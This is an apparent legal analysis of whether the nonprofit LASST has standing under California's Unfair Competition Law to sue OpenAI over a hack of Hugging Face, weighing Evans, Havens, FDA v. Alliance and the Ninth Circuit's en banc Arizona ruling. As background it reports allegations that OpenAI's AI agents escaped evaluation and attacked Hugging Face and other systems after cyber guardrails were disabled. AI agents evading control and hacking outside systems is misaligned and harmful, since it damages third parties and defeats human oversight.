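Because Aetna had won without a trial, the Supreme Court had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to CMA. It decided that the evidence was enough for a trial and reversed the judgment, but it did not find as fact that CMA had standing. CMA still had to prove that its staff had done the work in response to a threat to its mission, and that at least some of the work was independent of the lawsuit. It also had to show that Aetna's policy was unlawful or unfair, which no court had yet considered in detail.

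The justices also left open whether CMA had to meet the requirements for a class action, because the lower courts had ruled only on standing. Section 17203 of the UCL imposes those requirements on private plaintiffs who sue on behalf of others. Aetna said that they applied to CMA because the injunction would mainly benefit CMA's doctors. CMA said that it would mainly benefit the public, in which case an earlier ruling suggested that the requirements would not apply.

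### Cases since 2023

Lawyers who advise businesses expected the decision to encourage more lawsuits. Latham & Watkins' *California Supreme Court Rules on Unfair Competition Law* said that organizations had previously struggled to establish standing and that an "influx" of UCL cases might follow. Daily Journal's *Batten down the hatches* (2023) predicted that groups that routinely fight unfair business practices would use the ruling.

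In a San Diego case over alleged abuse at rodeos, Judge Wohlfeil (2024) of the San Diego Superior Court tentatively ruled that animal welfare groups had adequately alleged a mission of preventing cruelty to animals. The groups also said they had diverted resources to expose and prevent the abuse. The judge said that whether those costs were entirely independent of the lawsuit was a question of fact, which a court could not decide on a demurrer. This was a limited success for the groups on standing, because a tentative ruling is only a judge's provisional view before a hearing, and even a final order from a trial court does not bind other judges. Still, the reasoning follows naturally from the 2023 decision. If a complaint plausibly describes work that had a purpose apart from the lawsuit, the defendant will usually have to wait for the evidence before challenging it.

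A hospital trade group was less successful, though perhaps not because of standing. In its *Complaint for Unfair and Unlawful Business Acts and Practices* (2024), the California Hospital Association accused the insurer Anthem Blue Cross of failing to arrange timely care for patients who were ready to leave the hospital. In July 2025 a Los Angeles judge signed a judgment dismissing the claims on a demurrer, and the association planned to appeal (Johnson, *Hospital group's suit against Anthem dismissed, appeal planned*, 2025). A demurrer can succeed for many reasons, so the dismissal alone does not show that the association failed the 2023 test. In planning its appeal, the association cited violations of the state law that regulates health plans, which suggests that the parties were arguing at least partly about what that law required.

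It is hard to find a California case since 2023 in which an organization clearly failed the test. The bail agency's defeat in 2015 remains the best example of investigation costs that did not count. More recent failures may have gone largely unnoticed, because disputes over how a group's staff spent their time usually end in a trial judge's ruling or a settlement, and neither produces a published opinion.

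## Does LASST's lost staff time meet the test?

To show that it may sue OpenAI, LASST needs a judge to accept an argument with five premises:

1. LASST had a genuine mission before the hack.
2. OpenAI's conduct threatened that mission.
3. LASST's staff spent dozens of hours responding, and would otherwise have spent them on other projects.
4. At least some of that work was independent of any lawsuit under the Unfair Competition Law.
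5. LASST lost the hours because of the conduct it is suing over.

If all five are true, LASST has lost money or property in the sense that the California Supreme Court accepted in the doctors' case.

LASST says its staff diverted "dozens of hours" to briefing others about the hack. It had given three briefings by the time it sued, according to Bot Mutiny, and Constantin reports that LASST says it diverted money as well. Reporters have published few other facts about its response. They have not said which projects suffered, when the briefings took place or which regulators attended, and each of those details could matter.

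OpenAI has not publicly disputed any of the five premises, so its likely objections are inferred from the 2023 ruling and from what other defendants have argued.

### A mission older than the hack

LASST was about two years old when the hack happened. In its fundraising profile, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, the group describes its purpose as "using legal advocacy to make advances in science and technology safer".

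Much of LASST's earlier work concerned OpenAI. The group helped organize Not For Private Gain, a coalition that asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect OpenAI's charitable mission when the company proposed to restructure. LASST says this work helped convince OpenAI to drop its original plan and keep its nonprofit in control. That nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, is now one of the two defendants. LASST also helped write a brief that the advocacy group Encode filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

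Other projects had nothing to do with OpenAI. LASST organized virologists and public health professionals to file briefs in litigation over the origins of COVID-19, and it examined the corporate filings of Musk's xAI. It also followed AI court cases, including one about whether a company that uses AI agents is liable for what they do. The Hugging Face hack raised much the same question about an AI developer.

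This is good evidence of a genuine, preexisting mission. LASST's projects are much narrower than its stated aim of making science and technology safer, and unsafe conduct by an AI developer is close to their main subject. That weakens an objection OpenAI could raise, that the aim is so broad that almost any accident would fall within it. Aetna made the same complaint about its hypothetical "Californians for Fair Competition".

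OpenAI could also portray LASST as an old opponent waiting for something to sue over. LASST's best reply is that its earlier opposition helps it, because it was already arguing with OpenAI about safety in 2025 and so did not invent the concern to bring this case. The court in the doctors' case called the medical association "far from the type of disinterested plaintiff" that voters wanted to exclude, as Consumer Watchdog noted approvingly. LASST can say the same of itself, although its history is much shorter than that of the association, which was founded in 1856.

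A nonprofit founded on July 22, the day after OpenAI admitted that the models were its own, could not sue over the Hugging Face hack on this theory, even if it immediately began briefing regulators. When the hack happened, it would have had no mission to threaten and no projects to divert staff from. If it built up a real program of work over the next year, it might be able to sue over a later hack.

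### A threat to the mission, or just more work

OpenAI could argue that the hack didn't threaten LASST's mission because the group exists to respond to dangerous AI, and it did so when an AI developer lost control of its agents. Similarly, a large fire doesn't threaten a fire department's mission in any obvious sense, since the department exists to put out fires. OpenAI could even argue that the hack helped LASST's cause by giving regulators and the public a vivid example of the risks the group had been warning about.

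LASST can answer that its aim is to make AI safer, and that a developer whose carelessness keeps causing incidents makes this harder, however much attention the incidents attract. LASST alleges that OpenAI was careless in this way. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the complaint, OpenAI ran its evaluations without the filters it normally uses to stop models from pursuing risky cyber activity. If that made a serious accident more likely, it worked directly against LASST's aim.

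Earlier cases mostly support LASST here. Aetna's policy also gave the medical association more of its usual kind of work, and the Supreme Court still treated the policy as a threat. The association had a more tangible worry than LASST does, because Aetna could drop the association's members from its network. LASST's position is closer to that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which wanted a restaurant in the foie gras case to obey a law that protected birds and was not defending any members' income. Evans relied on the fund's case to show that a threat to an organization's mission can be enough.

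Most of LASST's work is advocacy, which weakens its position because Evans did not decide whether a purely political interest in an issue would be enough. OpenAI could argue that LASST suffered only a setback to its opinions about how companies should develop AI.

LASST would have a stronger argument if it could identify practical work that the hack disrupted. For instance, if a whistleblower had to wait two weeks for LASST's free legal advice because its attorneys were preparing a briefing, the hack would have interfered with a service to a particular person. Nobody has reported that this happened, but LASST should check its records for facts like this.

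LASST probably meets this requirement. The 2023 rule refers to "perceived unfair competition", which discourages judges from second-guessing a sincere organization about what endangers its work. Even a skeptical judge could see how an uncontrolled cyberattack by AI agents threatens a group that works on AI safety.

### What the hours were worth

The medical association estimated that it had diverted 200 to 250 hours. LASST's "dozens" of hours presumably means between 24 and 100, so its response took perhaps a tenth to a half as long.

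Suppose LASST's response took 40 hours, and the lawyers who did it earn $125,000 a year. A full-time employee has about 2,080 paid hours a year, so each hour costs LASST about $60, and the response cost about $2,400. At the same assumed wage, the medical association's response would have cost $12,000 to $15,000.

The gap should make no legal difference, since even a trifling loss is enough. If a judge counted only 4 of the 40 hours, LASST would still have lost $240 worth of staff time, far more than a buyer loses on a mislabeled lockset.

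LASST's smaller number of hours makes its claim more vulnerable if a court excludes some of them. If the court had rejected 150 of the medical association's hours, the association would still have had weeks of work to rely on. If LASST's total is near the bottom of the range, losing a dispute over a few days of legal research could eliminate most of it.

LASST's failure to name the other projects is a more serious gap. Salaried time counts as a loss only if the organization has to give something up to use it. If LASST's salaried lawyers prepared the briefings in their free time and still finished everything else on schedule, LASST itself lost nothing. OpenAI could reasonably ask which brief, report or records request LASST delayed.

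LASST's complaint alleges that the hours came from other projects, and the medical association was not much more precise. The Animal Legal Defense Fund was a little more specific, because its director described one kind of work it had postponed. LASST may need to prove only one such example.

The money LASST says it diverted could also help it show standing. A train ticket to a briefing or a fee for an outside security expert would be a simpler loss than salaried time, because LASST would have less money than it otherwise would have had. LASST would still have to show that it did not spend the money preparing to sue.

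### Work that LASST would have done anyway

An organization loses nothing if it would have done the same work without the defendant's conduct. In *Friends of the Earth v. Sanderson Farms* (2021), for example, two advocacy groups sued a chicken producer under California law, but in federal court. They said the company misled consumers by advertising its products as "100% Natural" while routinely giving its birds antibiotics, and claimed to have diverted resources to counteract the advertising.

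Both groups had long campaigned against the use of antibiotics in farming. After their representatives testified about their work, the courts found that the groups had continued this campaign much as they would have without the advertisements. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that they lacked standing.

The Ninth Circuit applied federal constitutional rules, so a California judge does not have to follow its decision. But section 17204 raises the same problem because it requires a loss "as a result of" the unfair competition. If an organization would have run a campaign anyway, the defendant's conduct didn't cause the campaign's cost.

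The California Supreme Court rejected a different argument, that the medical association lost nothing by doing its typical work. A group that spends every week on similar problems can still lose 40 hours to a new one if it displaces other work.

LASST has a good reply to any comparison with the chicken case. The groups in that case sued over advertising, but most of their work was about antibiotics. LASST briefed regulators on the Hugging Face hack, which is also the subject of its complaint, and it could not have planned those briefings before the hack happened.

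Still, the result could depend on what LASST had planned before the hack. Suppose it had already scheduled three briefings for August and September on the dangers of AI agents, and then replaced the planned examples with the Hugging Face hack. It would have prepared for and held those briefings anyway, so its only loss would be any extra time the new material took. It may have lost nothing if the change took no extra time.

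OpenAI might make a subtler version of the same argument. LASST's fundraising profile describes the group as "practical and responsive", and a responsive group presumably expects to spend part of each month on new incidents. If LASST keeps some staff time free for them, the hack may only have used time that another incident would have taken. The complaint that LASST's lawyers helped file for Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups mentions several other incidents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and access to an Australian government health database.

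LASST could reply that it could not spend the time it spent on the hack on those incidents. That seems right, since a reserve of staff time has value only if the organization can use it for something else. But the argument would be weaker if LASST would not otherwise have used the reserve.

### Separating the briefings from the lawsuit

In *Buckland v. Threshold Enterprises* (2007), the skin cream case, the plaintiff had no standing because she had spent her money only to sue. A deceived customer could have sued over the same purchase, but Katie Buckland, who ran a women's legal advocacy organization, was not deceived, and the Court of Appeal treated the price of the creams as, in effect, a cost of litigation. The California Supreme Court later disapproved a different part of the decision, which had required a loss that restitution could repair.

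Under this rule, whether LASST's staff time counts depends more on why employees spent it than on what they were doing. The medical association and the bail agency both investigated, but only the association's investigation could count, because the association was trying to avoid a lawsuit and the agency was preparing one.

The following table applies that distinction to work LASST's staff did or may have done.

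| Activity | Does it support standing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing a regulator about the hack | Probably | The regulator might act, which could make a private lawsuit unnecessary |
| Briefing nonprofits or the public | Probably | It spreads information about the risk, unless the aim was to recruit plaintiffs or promote a suit |
| Studying OpenAI's and METR's reports | In dispute | Staff needed the reports for both the briefings and the complaint |
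| Researching whether the hack broke California law | In dispute | A regulator might want the analysis, but LASST also needed it to sue |
| Drafting the complaint and working with co-counsel | No | This is a cost of the lawsuit |
| Publicizing the lawsuit | No | There would be nothing to publicize without it |

This sorting is harder for LASST than for an organization that runs clinics or shelters, because LASST's ordinary work resembles preparing a lawsuit. Its lawyers read technical reports, work out which laws a company may have broken and explain their conclusions to officials. A lawyer who wrote a memo on the hack in late August could have used it for both a briefing and the complaint.

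LASST's candid description of its research makes the test harder to meet. According to *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, its fact research is "designed to support legal interventions", and one reason it follows court decisions is to use new precedents in "impact litigation" (lawsuits that aim to change policy). OpenAI's lawyers could quote those passages to argue that LASST was preparing to sue from the day it heard about the hack.

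The timing gives their argument some support. The medical association sued about two years after it learned of Aetna's policy. LASST sued ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that the models were its own, and less than five weeks after OpenAI and METR published the reports on which much of the complaint relies. Some of the briefings may have taken place while LASST's lawyers were drafting the complaint.

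OpenAI could also suggest that LASST held the briefings to create standing. An experienced litigator would know from the 2023 decision that contacting regulators and informing the public had helped the medical association show standing. If LASST gave its three briefings mainly to copy that record, they would resemble Buckland's skin creams, a real purchase that was needed only for a lawsuit. There is no public evidence that LASST did this. But its lawyers should expect the question, and a good answer would show who asked for each briefing, when they asked, and whether anyone had decided to sue by then.

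Whitmer's explanation that LASST sued because Hugging Face was taking no action helps LASST somewhat. If LASST waited to see whether Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, would sue, its earliest work on the hack probably had a purpose other than suing. OpenAI could reply that LASST already had a lawsuit in mind while it waited.

LASST's best precedent is again the Animal Legal Defense Fund's case. The Fund is also a legal organization. When its lawyers presented the problem to the Napa authorities, they must have analyzed the same statute and restaurant visits that they later used in court. The Court of Appeal still found enough evidence of an independent purpose, because the authorities might have solved the problem themselves. LASST can make the same argument about the regulators it briefed. California's attorney general eventually sued OpenAI over the hack, although no report connects that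 decision with anything LASST said.

LASST also doesn't need to show that every hour counts. If its researchers would have read the METR report only once, for both purposes, a judge could exclude those hours and still count the hours its staff spent preparing and presenting the briefings.

OpenAI could also cite LASST's role as counsel in the November suit against five AI developers to argue that UCL litigation is now part of LASST's regular business. LASST also can't count any time it spent preparing that case, because Evans excluded the costs of "UCL litigation or preparations for such litigation" without limiting the exclusion to a plaintiff's own suit.

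A group that only brought UCL cases would fail the test, because every hour its lawyers spent on the hack would go to litigation or preparing for it. Suppose instead that a group mainly sued polluters under environmental laws and took a lawyer off a pollution case to work on the hack. The lost hours could count if the lawyer spent them briefing a state agency, but not if the lawyer spent them drafting a UCL complaint, because the test depends on how the hours were used.

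### What caused the loss

LASST has accused OpenAI of two kinds of wrongdoing, and its lost staff time is more closely connected to one than the other. The closer connection is to the claim under the anti-hacking law, which concerns what the agents did to Hugging Face's computers in July. LASST's staff gave briefings about that hack and would not have given them if it hadn't happened.

The unfairness claim is about how OpenAI develops and tests its models. According to Lotz, LASST alleges that the company disabled cyber guardrails and gave its agents tasks they could not solve in the intended way. These practices caused LASST no loss until they led to the hack. LASST therefore has the extra step of showing that the testing practices led to the break-in before it can connect them to its own staff's response.

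The state's lawsuit supports that step. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. These allegations are unproven, but a court that accepted them would have little trouble tracing the hack to OpenAI's testing practices.

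The time LASST spent on other incidents is a less certain basis for standing. According to Constantin, its complaint also describes a May attack on RubyGems, a service for sharing Ruby software, and attacks on Australian government websites. If part of a briefing covered those events, the time spent on that part might support a challenge to OpenAI's general practices, but it would do little to connect LASST's loss to the Hugging Face break-in.

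One act can be enough, because section 17200 covers any unlawful or unfair "business act or practice". OpenAI therefore could not avoid the claim by calling the hack a single accident.

OpenAI's more promising argument is that LASST caused its own loss. The agents damaged nothing at LASST, and no client or member was in trouble. Whitmer and his colleagues read the news and decided to respond. Aetna made a similar argument, and the Supreme Court answered that Aetna could have foreseen that threatened doctors would ask their association for help. As far as anyone has reported, Hugging Face did not ask LASST for anything.

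LASST can still argue that its response was foreseeable. OpenAI knew that some organizations watched it closely and took safety concerns to state officials, because LASST and its allies had recently done so over the company's restructuring. After hundreds of its agents attacked another company, OpenAI had good reason to expect that some of those organizations would brief regulators. Evans also doubted that UCL plaintiffs must satisfy the foreseeability test at all. If LASST only has to show that it would not have spent the time without the hack, its case on causation is fairly strong.

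This answer could apply to many other organizations. Dozens of nonprofits and university centers probably discussed the hack with officials or the public, and OpenAI could have foreseen that too. A judge might worry about letting all of them sue. LASST could reply that each would have to meet the other conditions, and that private plaintiffs can't obtain damages under the UCL. More successful plaintiffs therefore wouldn't multiply the compensation, though OpenAI might have to pay more in legal fees.

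A California court also would not require LASST to show that the injunction it wants would remedy its injury. The injunction would prevent future hacks, but it could not give back the hours LASST's staff have already spent. Federal plaintiffs must show that a court order would probably remedy their injury, but Evans noted that the voters who approved Proposition 64 borrowed the federal idea of injury in fact without that requirement.

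### What LASST must show at each stage

LASST's standing will probably survive a demurrer if OpenAI files one. The group's allegations closely follow the 2023 ruling and, as in the San Diego rodeo case, whether its work was independent of the lawsuit is likely to depend on evidence that a judge can't consider at that stage.

On a demurrer, OpenAI's best argument would be that the complaint lacks detail. Judges at that stage accept the facts a plaintiff alleges but not its legal conclusions, and "diverted" is a legal term as well as a description. OpenAI could argue that LASST's claim of diverted staff time is only a conclusion, because LASST doesn't name the projects and gives only an approximate number of hours. Even if the judge agreed, California courts normally let a plaintiff amend a complaint if it might be able to fix the problem. LASST could then add the dates of its briefings and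 name the work it postponed.

At summary judgment, OpenAI would first have to show that LASST could not prove some part of its standing, for example by citing a LASST employee's testimony that no other project had suffered. LASST would then have to produce enough evidence to justify a trial. As in the doctors' case, it would not necessarily need timesheets. A sworn statement from Whitmer describing the briefings, the hours and the delayed projects might be enough.

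Testimony can also undermine standing. The groups that sued the chicken producer lost largely because of what their own representatives said about their work. OpenAI's lawyers would question LASST's staff under oath about what they would have done in August and September without the hack. If staff answered honestly that they would probably have done something similar, that could hurt LASST's case.

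At trial, LASST would have to prove its account was more likely true than not. A judge would decide, since parties have no right to a jury in a UCL case. The judge could disbelieve an estimate that had been good enough at summary judgment, so calendars, emails, draft slides and records of hours would matter much more.

LASST may find that evidence awkward to use. The people who know how it spent those weeks are mostly lawyers, and some of them are running the case. California's ethics rules restrict lawyers from acting as advocates at a trial where they are likely to testify, but a client can consent, and even without consent Gerstein Harrow could question Whitmer. Confidentiality is a harder problem. To prove that its staff spent a day in September on a regulator's briefing and not on the complaint, LASST might have to show the court what its lawyers did that week, and much of that record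 could be legal work that it would normally refuse to disclose.

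## Why federal courts have become stricter, and whether it matters here

If LASST had sued in federal court, a judge would probably dismiss the case without considering how its staff spent August and September. Federal judges used to accept diverted staff time as an injury about as readily as the California Supreme Court did in 2023, but they have become much stricter. All eleven judges who decided the Ninth Circuit's *Arizona Alliance for Retired Americans v. Mayes* agreed that an organization can't sue merely because it spent resources responding to something it opposes. The court ruled on August 7, 2026, less than eight weeks before LASST filed its complaint.

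LASST sued in state court, where the federal rule does not apply directly. But California voters took the term "injury in fact" from federal law, and Justice Evans relied partly on federal cases that the Ninth Circuit has since overruled. OpenAI can therefore argue that California courts should become stricter too.

### The housing counselors

Article III of the US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". Judges have long read those words to require that the plaintiff have an injury in fact, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order would probably remedy it. An organization must meet the same standard as a person.

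In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a nonprofit called Housing Opportunities Made Equal (HOME) accused an apartment owner of racial steering, which means directing people toward or away from housing because of their race. HOME, based in the Richmond, Virginia area, helped people with low and moderate incomes find homes. It said the owner had lied to a Black HOME employee about which apartments were available.

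The US Supreme Court held that these allegations were enough for HOME to sue. A counselor can't send a client to a vacant apartment if the landlord hides the vacancy, so the steering damaged a service that HOME already provided. HOME also said it had spent significant resources identifying and counteracting the steering. The Court mentioned this "consequent drain on the organization's resources" and concluded that HOME had suffered more than a setback to its "abstract social interests".

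As Evans noted in 2023, the Court did not make clear whether HOME's injury was the damage to its counseling, the drain on its resources, or both. The answer matters to other organizations because few can show that a defendant damaged a service they provide, but almost all can show that they put resources into a problem they care about.

Lower courts mostly took the generous view. In the Ninth Circuit, an organization had to show only that the defendant had frustrated its mission and that it had diverted resources in response. Another appeals court let the Democratic Party challenge a voter identification law because the party would have to spend more to get its supporters to the polls. In Florida, a group that served food to homeless people could sue over a city's restrictions partly because its volunteers had spent time attending city meetings and organizing protests.

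Some judges objected to counting a group's spending on its own mission as an injury that gives it standing. In 2012 Judge Ikuta of the Ninth Circuit questioned how groups could be injured "by the very expenses that advanced their mission". In 2020 Judge Wilkinson of the Fourth Circuit complained that such a rule would give standing to "any entity with a policy position and a dollar".

### The abortion drug case

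The US Supreme Court rejected the generous view in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* in June 2024, eleven months after the California ruling. Four medical associations that opposed abortion had sued the Food and Drug Administration for relaxing its rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug. The associations did not prescribe or use the drug, and the new rules did not require them to do anything. They said they had still incurred costs by conducting their own studies of the drug's risks, drafting petitions to the agency and trying to educate the public.

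Justice Kavanaugh, writing for a unanimous Court, held that these costs did not give the associations standing. An organization that the defendant has not otherwise injured "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against what the defendant did. Kavanaugh thought the associations' theory would let every organization in America challenge almost any federal policy it disliked, as long as it spent a single dollar opposing it.

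The Court did not overrule *Havens*. Kavanaugh explained that HOME had campaigned but had also run a counseling service, and that the landlord's false information had "directly affected and interfered with" that service. He compared HOME to a retailer that sues a manufacturer for selling it defective goods. But he also called *Havens* "an unusual case" and said the Court had been careful not to extend it.

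### The Ninth Circuit overrules its own cases

Lower courts then had to decide how much had changed. A 2022 Arizona law required county officials to cancel a voter's registration after the voter registered in another county. Three organizations that register and educate voters feared that officials would sometimes cancel the new registration instead of the old one. They said they would have to spend time asking voters about past registrations, helping them cancel old ones and warning the public about the law.

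A federal judge blocked the law, but a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court held in *Arizona Alliance for Retired Americans v. Mayes* (2024) that the organizations had no standing to challenge the cancellation rule. Judge Nguyen dissented in part, arguing that the Supreme Court had not made new law in the abortion drug case, so the panel had no reason to abandon the circuit's earlier decisions.

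The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case en banc, before eleven judges. The day before the June 2025 hearing, the Arizona Attorney General's *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) said that new decisions from the Fifth and Sixth Circuits had both read the Supreme Court as narrowing the theory derived from *Havens*. The organizations replied the same day, in the Arizona Alliance for Retired Americans' *Response to Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025), that those decisions had no bearing on their case. They said the environmental group in the Fifth Circuit case had alleged only a setback to its abstract social interests.

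The eleven judges took more than a year to decide, and the organizations lost on the cancellation rule. Judge Johnstone, writing for a majority of six, held that an organization must show that the challenged conduct directly affects and interferes with its core activities. Diverting resources may be evidence of such an injury, but it "is not itself an injury-in-fact".

Johnstone thought the organizations' fear was speculative. Arizona already had procedures for canceling only the older registration, and the organizations conceded they had no evidence of officials canceling a new one under those procedures. Without a real threat to their registration work, the organizations had only the cost of responding, including educating voters, which was not enough for standing.

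The organizations did have standing to challenge another part of the law, which made it a felony to provide a "mechanism for voting" to someone registered in another state. They feared that prosecutors might apply it to their registration drives. The court found this fear credible enough for standing, although it thought the organizations were probably misreading the law.

The majority also overruled the standing analysis in seven of the circuit's earlier decisions. Evans had cited three of them in 2023, which concerned a suit by fair housing groups against a roommate-matching website, a federal translation policy that affected refugees, and restrictions on asylum. Evans also cited decisions from other circuits. The Ninth Circuit cannot overrule those, but judges elsewhere now have to reconsider them in light of the Supreme Court's ruling.

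Judge Bress, writing for the other five judges, wanted to go further. He was troubled by Johnstone's remark that a frustrated mission with a drain on resources "sometimes may be" an injury. He also thought the majority had implied, by calling the danger to voters speculative, that the organizations could have sued if the danger were real. In his view they would have lacked standing even then, because the cancellation rule affected voters and only gave the organizations more of their usual work.

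He compared them to a law firm that advises oil companies. A new drilling regulation might make the firm's clients need more advice, but nobody would let the firm challenge the regulation for that reason.

### Interference and response

Federal courts now look at what the defendant did to an organization's work, separately from what the organization chose to do in response. Suppose a legal aid clinic gives advice by telephone, and a company's faulty software disables the clinic's phones for a week. The company has interfered with an existing service. If the same software disables a hospital's phones and the clinic writes a report about it, the clinic has only responded. Its lawyers might spend 40 hours on the problem in either case, but those hours would support standing only in the first.

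The distinction is harder to apply when a defendant's conduct leaves an organization's clients needing more help. If the software fault gave hundreds of hospital patients legal problems, the clinic might have longer queues and less time for each client. Bress would probably treat this like the oil law firm's extra work. The majority did not say how it would decide such a case, and Johnstone expressly left such questions to later cases.

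LASST could argue in federal court that it already provides a service by explaining AI risks to officials and advising whistleblowers, and that the hack pulled its lawyers away from that service. It could also point out that the hack happened, whereas the Arizona organizations only feared that registrations would be canceled. Those organizations also had to clearly show an injury at the start of their case because they were seeking a preliminary injunction. LASST would only have to plausibly allege one to survive a motion to dismiss.

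OpenAI would argue that LASST's three briefings were the kind of work that did not count toward standing in the abortion drug case. The medical associations had also gathered information, taken it to a regulator and tried to educate the public. That work did not give them standing, even though the FDA had changed its rules. If briefing officials is LASST's core activity, the hack gave LASST something to brief them about and did not impede that work.

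OpenAI's description seems closer to what the federal judges meant. LASST's lawyers had less time for other projects only because LASST reassigned them. Proof that a whistleblower had to wait for advice would help LASST under California's rule, but even that might not be enough in federal court, because LASST's choice would also have caused the delay.

LASST would have a much better federal case if OpenAI's agents had broken into its own files. The case would also be closer to *Havens* if OpenAI had lied to LASST about the hack and LASST had given a whistleblower bad advice as a result. Nobody has reported either of these things. In *Havens*, HOME also had a right to truthful information under the federal Fair Housing Act, and LASST would need to find a comparable right.

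The doctors' association in the case Evans decided might have fared better in federal court, because there it could have sued on behalf of the doctors whom Aetna threatened to drop. The Unfair Competition Law does not allow that. The difference could help LASST only if the hack harmed one of its members.

### Whether California should follow the federal courts

Article III limits only federal courts, and a state may let people sue in its own courts without any injury, as California did under this law until 2004. Proposition 64 made it uncertain whether stricter federal standing rules apply to this law. Its findings, as Evans noted, declare an intent to limit suits to plaintiffs "injured in fact under the standing requirements of the United States Constitution", but section 17204 itself requires "injury in fact" without mentioning the Constitution.

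OpenAI can argue that the voters adopted a federal requirement and that the US Supreme Court decides what that requirement means. Evans wrote that the words "lost money or property" only limit the qualifying injuries to economic ones. On that reading, every loss that gives a plaintiff standing in California must also be an injury in fact under federal law. If federal courts no longer regard diverted staff time as such an injury, arguing that the time was valuable does not help LASST.

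OpenAI could also argue that the federal rule did not really change in 2024. Kavanaugh called the generous reading of *Havens* "incorrect", which suggests that the Constitution never allowed it. If so, the voters in 2004 adopted the strict rule without knowing it, and Evans relied on lower courts' mistakes.

LASST has several answers. The least convincing is that the reference to the Constitution appears only in Proposition 64's findings. Evans refused to give the findings legal force of their own, but she also used them to explain where "injury in fact" came from. A court can use the findings to interpret the statute's words, and OpenAI would only be asking it to do that.

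The more persuasive view is that voters adopted the term "injury in fact" as courts understood it in 2004. Two years earlier, the Ninth Circuit had let a fair housing group sue because a landlord's discrimination had forced it to divert resources. The trial court had awarded the group more than $16,000 for those resources. A lawyer who read Proposition 64 before the election would reasonably have thought that an organization could still sue on this basis.

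However, it isn't clear that the voters meant to adopt federal law only as it stood on that date. When one California statute refers to a specific provision of another, courts usually apply the provision as it stood at the time, but they usually read a reference to a whole body of law to include later changes. "The standing requirements of the United States Constitution" sounds more like a reference to a body of law, which favors OpenAI, although courts did not design this distinction for constitutional doctrines that judges develop case by case.

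LASST could also argue that the new federal cases are mainly about causation. When an organization pays its staff to oppose something, the cost is real and easy to measure. Kavanaugh was troubled that the organization had brought the cost on itself. California deals with that problem through its own causation requirement, and Evans held that a voluntary response can satisfy it. But Johnstone and Kavanaugh both discussed self-inflicted costs as part of injury, which makes this argument harder for LASST.

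The reasons for the federal rule also apply less strongly in California. Standing keeps federal judges from taking over decisions that belong to Congress, the president or the states. That concern would not arise here, because LASST is asking a state court to enforce a state consumer law against OpenAI, a private company. But the voters were worried about lawyers who sued businesses for clients with no stake in the dispute, and a strict rule would address that worry too.

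Before she turned to the federal cases, Evans had concluded that diverting salaried staff time is an economic loss, partly by comparing it with the loss in the lockset case. She called the federal decisions "persuasive authority", which a state court may follow but does not have to. If they became less persuasive, her reasons that did not depend on federal law would remain.

If the California Supreme Court took up the question, it would probably keep its rule in some form. All seven justices joined the 2023 opinion, and courts are usually reluctant to abandon their interpretation of a statute so soon, especially when the legislature can propose a change to the voters.

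The court could still move closer to the federal rule without overruling itself. Evans already required a threat to the organization's mission, partly to exclude injuries that a group creates for itself, which was also Kavanaugh's concern. The court could decide that this means a threat to services the organization provides, not just to causes it supports. The doctors' association would still have standing because it helped doctors deal with insurers. LASST might lose, but so might the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Evans relied on the fund's foie gras case, so the court would have to explain why that case no longer applied.

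### What a trial judge can do now

The San Francisco judge who hears LASST's case must follow the California Supreme Court's interpretation of section 17204, even if its reasoning relied on federal cases that other courts have since rejected. The Courts of Appeal are also bound by that interpretation until the California Supreme Court changes it. The US Supreme Court has final authority over the meaning of Article III but not of section 17204, and neither Kavanaugh nor the Ninth Circuit was interpreting that section.

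The judge should therefore refuse if OpenAI asks for the case to be dismissed simply because the Ninth Circuit has overruled three decisions that Evans cited. OpenAI might make the argument anyway, so that it can raise it in a higher court.

OpenAI has a better chance with the question that Evans left open, whether a threat to pure issue advocacy is enough for standing. The US Supreme Court has since largely answered no for federal courts. A California judge could find that answer persuasive and hold that LASST's briefings were pure advocacy, while still following the 2023 ruling. LASST would reply that the Animal Legal Defense Fund's efforts to have the foie gras ban enforced were advocacy too, and that Evans approved of the decision in the Fund's case.

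The argument could reach the higher courts before a trial. In the lockset case, the Court of Appeal reviewed the buyers' standing at the pleading stage, and the California Supreme Court then reversed its decision. If the judge let LASST's complaint proceed, OpenAI could ask the Court of Appeal for early review, though that court can decline. The Court of Appeal would also have to follow Evans, so OpenAI would need the state Supreme Court to take the case to get a new rule.

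### If OpenAI moved the case to federal court

A defendant can move a case from state to federal court, which lawyers call removal, only if the plaintiff could have filed it in federal court. OpenAI might want removal because LASST would then face the stricter rule, but it would have trouble showing that LASST could have filed there.

One way for OpenAI to move the case to federal court is to show that it arises under federal law. Bot Mutiny describes only California claims in LASST's complaint. Hacking can also break federal law, but a plaintiff may generally choose to rely on state law alone. A federal defense would not normally make the case removable either.

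The other way into federal court is diversity jurisdiction, which covers disputes worth more than $75,000 between citizens of different states. An injunction that changed how OpenAI tests its models could easily be worth that much. The citizenship requirement is harder to meet. A corporation is a citizen of both the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its main place of business. The Florida Attorney General, who is also suing OpenAI, lists the OpenAI Foundation as a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco. OpenAI (2025) gave a San Francisco address for it in a court filing against Elon Musk. If LASST is also a citizen of California or Delaware, there is no diversity.

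Even if LASST is a citizen of neither state, federal law generally bars a defendant from using diversity to remove a case from its home state's courts. Diversity jurisdiction is meant to protect outsiders from local bias, and a company based in San Francisco doesn't need that protection in a San Francisco court. Some defendants have tried to avoid this bar by removing a case before the plaintiff formally serves them. A plaintiff can also lose the bar's protection by not objecting in time, so LASST would have to act promptly.

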